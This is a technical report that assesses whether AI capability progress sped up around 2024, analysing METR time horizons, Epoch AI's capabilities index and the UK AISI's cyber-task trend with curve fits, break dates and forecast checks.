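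The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the apparent speed-up came from the new suite. On the old suite, the horizon doubled 1.9 times a year over the whole period and 3.4 times a year since 2024, a difference of 1.5. On the new suite, the difference is 2.3. So about two thirds of the apparent speed-up was already there on the old suite, and the other third appeared with the new one. That third may still be real, since METR considers the new suite better overall, and the two fits use slightly different sets of models.

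### Errors that affect mainly the newest models

Errors that grow with model ability are the most likely to be mistaken for a speed-up, because they raise the newest models' time horizons most. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined several of these errors, using Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, as its main example.

The March correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR calculated its 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024 before this correction. If the newest horizon fell by 20% and the oldest stayed the same, the doubling time would rise to about 94 days.

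The shape of the logistic curve causes a similar problem. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when models occasionally fail these, the fit makes the whole curve shallower. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a greater length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. The same change made little difference to other models, whose 50% horizons were further from the end of the suite.

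METR tried other curves, which reduced the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

Errors in the task lengths also affect the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimates, because an upward error can place a task among the longest. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons responded, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it reduced that of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is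 crude. When METR added as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

Capping every task's estimated length at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. Several models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't be the main cause of the long horizons.

Another concern is that about 15% of the suite is public. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three tasks that Opus 4.5 had passed 0%, 25% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can move a horizon. Another forum post, *How to game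 the METR plot*, had made a related criticism of the 2025 measurements. Only 14 tasks were in the range of one to four hours, which the leading models had then reached. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

### A flat stretch before the rise

The speed-up also looks larger because progress was slow just before it. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes the same near-plateau on the old suite, where the horizon rose from 5 minutes to 9, and a similar one among models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

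A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore starts at a low point, and some of the fast growth afterwards could have been a return to the old trend. The table extends GPT-4's horizon at the long-run pace of one doubling every 196.5 days and compares the results with METR's measurements.

| Model | Release | Long-run pace from GPT-4 | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
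| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 43 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 52 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 hour 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1 hour 53 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 11 hours 59 minutes |

When METR published its first paper in March 2025, the fast growth of 2024 could still have been a return to the old trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 1.4 times above that trend extended from GPT-4, well within the model's error bars. Later models are two to five times above it and the gap has widened, which a return to the old trend can't explain. So the 2025 and 2026 models are much better evidence of a change than the 2024 models, even though the fitted break falls in 2024.

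The long-run pace is slightly too fast for this comparison because it was fitted to data that include the recent models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every 7.3 months (223 days). The recent models would be even further above a trend line based on that pace.

### When the pace changed

At least three analyses have estimated a break date from METR's series. One forum analyst fitted a line with one kink to the record-setting models. It had a lower BIC than a straight line, and its faster trend started around February or March 2024. A commenter with long experience of such fits predicted that the date would be unstable, so the analyst refitted the kinked line a few thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the points. The median break date was late April 2024, the 5th percentile was the start of 2023, and the 95th was the second week of May 2024.

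This spread understates the uncertainty because any two of these samples share most of their points, which makes them more alike than two independent sets of models would be. The usual correction when dropping a fifth of the data is to double the spread. The dates are also lopsided, with the latest 25% of them falling in the days just before GPT-4o's release on 13 May. The fit seems to depend heavily on GPT-4o's low horizon, the last point of the flat stretch.

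Another forum analyst used AIC and let statistical software choose the date of the kink, which came out as March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. These results are barely independent because, as METR explains in its note on the limits of the measure, both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so a change at one end of the curve affects the other. The analyst also found that a smooth upward curve fitted much better than a straight line, though not as well as the kink. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis of the same series, argues that the data are too weak to choose between different growth curves. If growth accelerated smoothly, spring 2024 is only where the two best-fitting straight lines meet.

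Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to October 2024 and estimates a 40% acceleration. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, a much smaller change than the drop from 196 days to 89 in METR's fits. The later date may explain some of the difference, because a break in October puts the gains of mid-2024 in the earlier segment, which makes the old pace look faster and the change smaller.

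The date of the speed-up matters because the most popular explanation for it is the arrival of reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a computer can check. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's October date fits this explanation well. The forum analysts' dates are five to seven months too early for it, and the first analyst noted that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend line.

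But an early break date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The joined fit forces the two lines to meet, which gives the wrong date if the new models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. For example, if the horizon doubled every seven months until September 2024, jumped by half a doubling (about 40%), and then doubled every four months, the steeper line extended backwards would cross the old one 4.7 months earlier, in late April 2024. That is the forum analyst's median date, even though the change in this example happened in September.

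The models released between April and September 2024 can help separate these accounts. If reasoning models caused the whole change, these earlier models should lie on the old trend. GPT-4o does not lie above it. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming for a model without built-in reasoning, and some commenters suspected that Anthropic had already trained it with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If so, the training method came before the long chains of thought. Epoch AI later found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted METR's series best, as *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports. The first forum analyst also came to favour reasoning as the cause after fitting the two groups separately.

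Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act over many steps might explain the growth since 2024. They thought researchers might keep finding gains from this training, which could keep growth above the old pace, or the early gains might be a one-time boost from easy improvements. They considered the faster pace more likely. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow faster than the rest of that compute.

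### Scoring the forecasts of 2025

In March 2025, a forecaster had to choose between METR's seven-month doubling time and a recent doubling time of roughly three to five months. The table projects both trends forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, using four months for the faster one. The measurements are in minutes on the new suite, and the first three include METR's 95% intervals.

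| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 71 | 80 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 102 | 153 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 146 | 284 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 185 | 430 | 719 (after the March correction) |

The forecast for February 2026 was about 3 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 7 hours with a four-month doubling time. METR measured 12 hours, nearly four times the slow forecast and 1.7 times the fast one. For each of the first three models, the slow forecast fell just below METR's interval and the fast forecast fell inside it. These results are not independent, because all the forecasts start from the same measurement.

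The starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, is fairly stable across estimates, at 59 minutes in the first paper, 56 in METR's later table for the old suite and 60 on the new one. But its interval on the new suite runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from that range, a seven-month doubling time gives a forecast of 1.6 to 5.4 hours for February 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives 3.8 to 12.7 hours. Only the four-month forecast reaches METR's figure. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 faced the same tasks, the growth between them is probably less uncertain than these ranges imply.

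METR also corrected its scoring in March, between the 60-minute and 12-hour measurements. The correction lowered the newest horizons, so it doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low. The choice of method for Opus 4.6 matters more. The next table shows how long each doubling took between the two models under METR's alternative methods, assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
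|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3.2 |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 3.7 |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 3.9 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 4.0 |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.7 |

Most of these alternative estimates put Opus 4.6 close to the four-month forecast, so it is unclear whether horizons doubled faster than every four months or METR's standard fit overestimates the newest horizon. The seven-month forecast holds only if the lowest of these estimates is right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval, which is unlikely. That forecast had also failed to match the horizons of three earlier models, which were less affected by these problems.

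Starting from o3 instead is more favorable to the slow trend, because o3's horizon was already well above the line. A seven-month doubling from o3's 121 minutes would have reached 5.3 hours by February 2026, and a four-month doubling would have reached 10.8 hours. METR's 12-hour figure is still much closer to the faster forecast.

The comparison looked different a few months earlier. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released on 19 November 2025, had a horizon of 173 minutes. That is a doubling time of about eight months, which would have suggested that the fast period was over. A month later, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 was four and a half months. Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a forecaster who treated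 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a return to the old pace would have reported a false break.

METR also wrote in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the first paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. It still described one doubling every six to seven months as the long-run trend and one of the paper's most important results, and said the paper was right to focus on it. That slower rate summarizes 2019 to 2025 well, but it would have been a poor forecast for the following year.

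Later forecasts had the same difficulty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes software forecasts she had made a month earlier, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The pace of 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. In February, Opus 4.6 closed about half the gap between five and 20 hours. Even if growth returned to one doubling every 196.5 days, the horizon would pass 167 hours in early 2028, before the start of the first paper's 80% interval.

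The new suite can no longer test these forecasts well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and listed the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. That horizon, about 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies a doubling time of 3.6 months or less, if the measurement can be trusted that far. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a four-month doubling time would have reached the 16-hour limit in June 2026, and a seven-month doubling time in June 2027. Any further speed-up or slowdown in 2026 would therefore fall in the range where the suite is least reliable.

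## Epoch AI's evidence for an acceleration in capabilities

METR built its series from one suite of tasks, mostly in software, which is now too easy to measure the newest models well. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks of varying difficulty, so it can track models for longer. Epoch AI has searched it for a break several times since late 2025, and each time found that the best models improved roughly twice as fast after some point in 2024 as before it. The analyses differ on when the pace changed and how slow progress was before then. They also don't establish whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

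### Many benchmarks on one scale

A model's score on a benchmark depends on how able the model is and how hard the benchmark is. Epoch AI expresses this with the same logistic function σ that METR applies to task lengths:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, and *D* and α are the difficulty and slope of benchmark *b*. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

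No model has been tested on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to find the values that best reproduced those scores. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

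A benchmark's slope determines how many index points a gain in score corresponds to. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

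The formula would predict the same benchmark scores if an analyst doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or added the same number to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out 413 days apart, so the index rose by 17.7 points a year between them by definition. A rate such as 15 points a year is meaningful only as a ratio to the rate in another period, because different reference points would multiply both rates by the same number.

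Even the ratio depends on the assumption that scores follow logistic curves. One set of benchmarks distinguishes the 2022 models from each other and another distinguishes the 2026 models, and each set's estimated slopes determine the size of a point in that period. If ARC-AGI's true slope were 0.16 instead of 0.21, going from 20% to 80% would be worth 17 points instead of 13. A similar error in the older benchmarks' slopes would stretch or shrink the early part of the series, and the chart would show a measurement break, a change of pace caused only by the scale.

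### A kink in April 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting some older models with only three benchmark scores instead of the usual minimum of four. The data covered 149 models up to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two joined lines at each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error.

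The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. The record score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. Two lines joined at the break fit better than a single straight line on both BIC (47.0 against 50.4) and AIC (43.6 against 48.8). Epoch AI correctly counted the break date as a parameter in both scores.

Epoch AI also expresses the BIC gap as a Bayes factor of 5.7. If the line and the kink were considered equally likely beforehand, the kink now has a probability of about 85%. This is moderate support, and correlated errors would weaken it. The small sample also weakens it, since correcting the AIC for sample size reduces the gap between the two fits from 5.2 points to about 1.6.

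The researchers then drew 2,000 bootstrap samples, and the kink had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the interval for the break date from March 2023 to August 2024.

Newer models allow a small test of the fit. Gemini 3 Pro held the record when the data ended, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 9.4 points higher. Over the intervening 203 days, the post-break pace implies a gain of 8.6 points and the earlier pace 4.6. This comparison slightly favors the faster pace, because a record-setter is always at a high point on the day it appears. By the start of September 2026, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score, and the two paces implied total gains of 12.1 and 6.5 points. GPT-6 Astra took the lead later that month.

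### Separate lines for reasoning models

The interval for the April break ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Taken literally, the fit places the change in pace before reasoning models existed. But Epoch AI allowed only a kink, with no jump, which can make the estimated date too early, as with METR's series.

Epoch AI took a different approach in an analysis of data from 1 September 2026. It split the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and fitted a separate line to the record-setters in each. The two lines overlap between September 2024 and February 2025, when developers were releasing both kinds. This analysis also left out all models from before 2023.

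| | Joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 17, from December 2021 | 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning, from March 2023 |
| Date of the change | April 2024, estimated | September 2024, set by the first reasoning models |
| Earlier pace (points a year) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Later pace (points a year) | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Jump | None allowed | About 4.7 points |

The jump in the last row is the vertical distance between the two lines on 12 September 2024, and it equals almost nine months of progress at the earlier pace. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. The April and September dates can therefore describe the same event.

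The non-reasoning series complicates this account. Its record hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then climbed to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. A line through the nine non-reasoning record-setters from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by about 11 points a year. So the 6 points a year that Epoch AI reports averages an almost flat year and a fast one. The fast year began before the first reasoning models, which favours a break in early 2024.

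Epoch AI's labels cannot settle the matter either. It labels every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven it names, and every later model as reasoning. From March 2025 onwards, the label therefore adds no information beyond the release date. Epoch AI also warns that developers made several changes within a few months of each other. They used more computing power to answer each question, did more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning.

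### How uncertain the earlier pace is

Models from before 2024 were tested on fewer of the benchmarks, so their scores are much less certain. In the December 2025 data, GPT-5.1 has an interval of 148.8 to 152.0, about three points wide. GPT-4's interval of 114.6 to 132.7 is 18 points wide, equal to more than two years of progress at the earlier pace. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia built in early 2022, has an interval 33 points wide.

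The earlier pace also depends heavily on the starting model. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scored 104.0, and GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 three months later. The index rose about 10 points a year between Gopher and Claude 3 Opus, but only about 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023, although it says that leaving them out does not change its conclusions much.

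Leaving them out gives GPT-4 more influence. In the analysis with separate lines, it is the only non-reasoning record-setter from 2023, and the other nine all came out within a single year. By the time of that analysis, more benchmark results had narrowed the interval for GPT-4's score to 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4 moves from the top of this interval to the bottom and the other nine scores stay the same, the non-reasoning pace rises from 4.7 to 8.8 points a year. The reasoning pace of 14.2 points a year would then fall from 3.0 to 1.6 times the non-reasoning pace.

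A single overrated model at the start of a series can create much of an apparent acceleration. The estimate of the later pace is more certain because it uses 13 models with narrow intervals. Most of the uncertainty about the size of the speed-up therefore comes from the years before it, and only more tests of models from those years can reduce that uncertainty.

### What the Bayesian model changes

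In November 2026, Epoch AI began calculating the index with a Bayesian model. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry say that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The original method searched for the single set of values that best fitted the scores. The Bayesian model produces a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. An AI model's published score is the average of its capability distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

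The logistic formula stays the same, but Epoch AI now estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so erratic benchmarks have less influence on the scores. It also assumes that benchmark slopes come from a common distribution, which keeps the estimated slope of a benchmark with few results closer to the typical value. This makes it less likely that one poorly measured benchmark stretches part of the scale.

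The rule for including models is also stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after Epoch AI adjusts for each benchmark's range. Scores near 0% or 100% are little help in measuring ability, because very different models all score about the same there.

The two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed at 130 and 150 with no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The trend since 2024 passes close to both, so its slope will look fairly certain. Models from 2022 and 2023 lie outside the range between the two, and any error in the estimated distance between the reference models also changes their scores. The new method describes this uncertainty better, but it cannot replace scores that nobody collected at the time.

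The change does not confirm or refute either break date, because Epoch AI calculated both from scores produced before it. Ordinary data updates had already moved individual scores by about a point. For example, o3-pro fell from 148.8 to 147.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 154.0 to 153.1 between December 2025 and September 2026.

The Bayesian model allows a better test for breaks, because each fit normally produces 4,000 complete sets of plausible scores. An analyst could search for a break in every set and see how much the break's date and the trend slopes vary. This would account for errors that many models share, such as a wrong slope for a benchmark they all took. Epoch AI's September analysis did something similar for its trend lines, using 500 bootstrap samples of the index.

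### Could the index reveal a sudden acceleration?

Researchers worry that AI systems could speed up AI research and make capabilities suddenly grow several times faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether the index would quickly show such an acceleration.

The researchers simulated capabilities that grew steadily and then accelerated at a known date, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these trends and estimated capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted a trend with one break to the frontier models, estimating the break date from the data. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes on either side of the break passed a threshold.

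The simulations covered accelerations of 2x, 4x and 8x, noise between half and four times a baseline level, and cases where either all models or only a quarter of them accelerated. With baseline noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a 2x acceleration within two to three months. Raising the noise from the lowest to the highest level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

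The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on how soon it was detected. The method detected a 4x acceleration only slightly sooner than a 2x or an 8x one. This may be because the speed of detection depends mostly on how soon new frontier models appear, or because noise triggered some of the detections.

The second possibility is a serious concern. When the researchers simulated a constant pace of progress, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the amount of data. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of a real acceleration in some period, and the method never misses one, then at the average false-positive rate a detection raises that chance only to about 40%.

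The test could detect an acceleration within months because a few noisy points can push a ratio of two slopes past a threshold. Establishing a moderate change of slope can take about two years of readings. The researchers call their method fairly ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

The method found a break in the real data in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, where one unit on the paper's original scale equals about 24 points on today's index. The ratio was 1.95, just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so the speed-up did not count as a detection. A ratio that high would also not be very unusual in the simulations without any acceleration. But the real series has more than a year of data after the break, and a false break should become less likely as such data accumulate.

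The researchers also fitted a line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. This forecast slightly underestimated progress. They chose that date because reasoning models were about to arrive, so the exercise shows how well a forecast does when it is made at an unusually bad time.

### Four metrics and eight curves

The analyses so far compared a few curves on a single index. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability and judged them by how well they forecast later models' results.

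Two of the measures were the capabilities index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The researchers built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, whose hardest tier contains research-level problems, and the other from WeirdML V2. For both, they estimated ability from answers to individual questions or tasks, so that hard questions counted differently from easy ones.

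| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | Constant within each type, with a jump and a new slope allowed |
| Kink, if the BIC prefers it | One line or two joined lines | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Accelerates very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
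| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Accelerates, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The time horizon is on a log scale, so an exponential curve means that doubling times shrink at a steady rate. The researchers did not allow any of the five smooth curves at the bottom of the table to bend downwards, so the comparison can show whether progress was steady or sped up, but not a gradual slowdown.

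The researchers scored the curves by how well they predicted the results of later models. For the capabilities index, they first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the models that followed. They then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each, until the end of the series. The first fit used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

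They measured the error for the next model and for all models within three, six, nine and 12 months. They chose six months as the main test in advance, which kept them from picking the most favourable of the five results afterwards. Predicting only later models is also a fairer test than the cross-validation in Epoch AI's 2024 compute study.

The researchers also repeated everything on four versions of the data:

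- only models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises gradually from one record to the next

The gradual series prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points. It removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these runs joined a set of best-performing fits. In a series of 20 models or fewer, one such run is enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal test.

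A single line fit poorly on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split fit best across these three, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves also fit each measure well, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models fit best.

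The success of the reasoning split is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI knew by 2026 that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had to decide, after one or two releases, to give these models their own trend line. Before then, that line would have had no data. A forecaster using the smooth curves would not have had to make this decision.

The study also has few independent tests. Its forecasts for the capabilities index cover about 22 months, from June 2024 to the study's publication. That is fewer than four separate six-month periods, all in the same stretch of fast progress. So the study gives good evidence that a line fitted to early data would have forecast too little progress since 2024, but much less evidence about which accelerating curve is right.

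### Why the accelerating curves are so hard to tell apart

Over a few years, a curve with a kink and a smooth curve can be almost identical. Suppose an index grows for three years, with its pace rising steadily from 4 to 16 points a year. The table compares the index with four curves that fit it closely. Levels are in points above the index's value at the midpoint.

| Curve | Largest gap from the index in the three years | Level at the end of the data | Six months later | 18 months later |
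|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.0 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| Kink, from 7 to 13 points a year | 0.8 | 18.8 | 25.3 | 38.3 |
| Quadratic (the index itself) | 0 | 19.5 | 28.0 | 48.0 |
| Exponential | 0.4 | 19.5 | 29.2 | 55.7 |
| Hyperbola | 0.6 | 19.5 | 30.3 | 68.3 |

The kinked curve never differs from the smooth growth curve by more than 0.8 points, while even recent AI models have intervals at least three points wide. With about 20 models, no test could reliably distinguish curves this close. The straight line is easier to reject because it misses by three points at both ends.

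The four accelerating curves are similar over the period the data cover, and six months after the data end they still differ by only five points. Individual models often lie two points from their trend, so Epoch AI's six-month test can hardly distinguish the curves either. After 18 months the curves differ by 30 points, and the hyperbola becomes infinite two years after that.

The reasoning models offer a more direct check on whether progress is still speeding up. If growth is accelerating smoothly, rather than having changed once in 2024, the newer models should be improving faster than the earlier ones. In the September 2026 data, a line fitted to the record-setting models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.1 points a year, and a line fitted to those from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 rises by 16.7. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be noise. Epoch AI describes the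 reasoning frontier as advancing linearly, which fits the data well, but so would a mild continuing acceleration.

For a forecast of a year or less, the choice between the kink and the separate lines matters little, because their paces of 15.5 and 14.2 points a year differ by only 1.3 points. That is about a quarter of a doubling of METR's time horizon, at roughly five points per doubling. A five-year forecast requires choosing between a line and a curve, and the index data are of little help in making that choice.

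### The concentration on mathematics and programming

The three measures that show a speed-up overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They cover mostly the same models, and three of the mathematics index's sources (MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME) are also in the capabilities index. METR's tasks come mainly from software. If developers trained their models more heavily on material that resembles these tests, all three measures would show a speed-up.

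Mathematics and programming also suit reinforcement learning, because a computer can check many of the answers. Epoch AI points out that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers. Its evidence therefore supports a real acceleration on tasks with them, but the pace elsewhere is an open question.

WeirdML V2 is an exception because it tests programming but shows a steady trend. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. If that explains the steady trend, then even within programming the speed-up depends on whether models can try things out and correct themselves. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected, and the steady trend is weak evidence against one.

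The capabilities index gives each model one number, which the researchers found predicts most benchmark scores well. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Even a broad index will rise faster than general ability if its benchmarks lean towards skills that developers have targeted. The researchers acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

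Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the index. The test measured ability at a single point in time, so showing whether progress on this kind of work also sped up would require comparable results going back to 2023.

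## The UK AI Security Institute's repeated re-fitting of its cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and in April it tested two new models that were far above both trend lines. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 AISI post, describes both estimates and the April results.

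### What AISI measures

AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to its own "narrow cyber suite". In each task, a model must find and exploit a security weakness in a self-contained target system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the suite had 70 tasks in July 2026, ranging in difficulty from non-specialist to expert level.

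AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's 80% horizon, a stricter measure than METR's usual 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) per task. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The cap makes old and new models easier to compare, but it holds back the newest ones most, because they gain most from extra tokens. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would improve further with more. The trend measured under the cap therefore probably understates how fast models are improving.

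### From eight months to 4.7

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the eight-month estimate as an upper bound on the doubling time. The length of tasks that models could complete at a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

One reason is that AISI evaluated later versions of some models released before 2025 but plotted them at their original release dates. If the later versions were better, the older models appear too capable for their dates. This flattens only the early part of the line, which could exaggerate a later speed-up.

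In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. That is growth of 5.9x a year, up from 2.8x.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Models covered | Success rate | Token limit per task | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% and 80% | Not stated | Described as an upper bound |
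| February 2026 | 4.7 months | Late 2024 onwards | 80% | 2.5 million | 4.1 to 5.0 months if any one model is left out |
| May 2026 | No new estimate | Two models from April 2026 added | 80% | 2.5 million | Large upper error bars for both new models |

AISI does not give the number of models behind either estimate, saying only that it is small, and smaller still for the older estimates. The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months shows that no single model determines the trend, but it is not a confidence interval. The jackknife, a standard way to turn such a range into a standard error, gives at least 0.6 months, so a 95% interval would span at least about 3.5 to 5.9 months.

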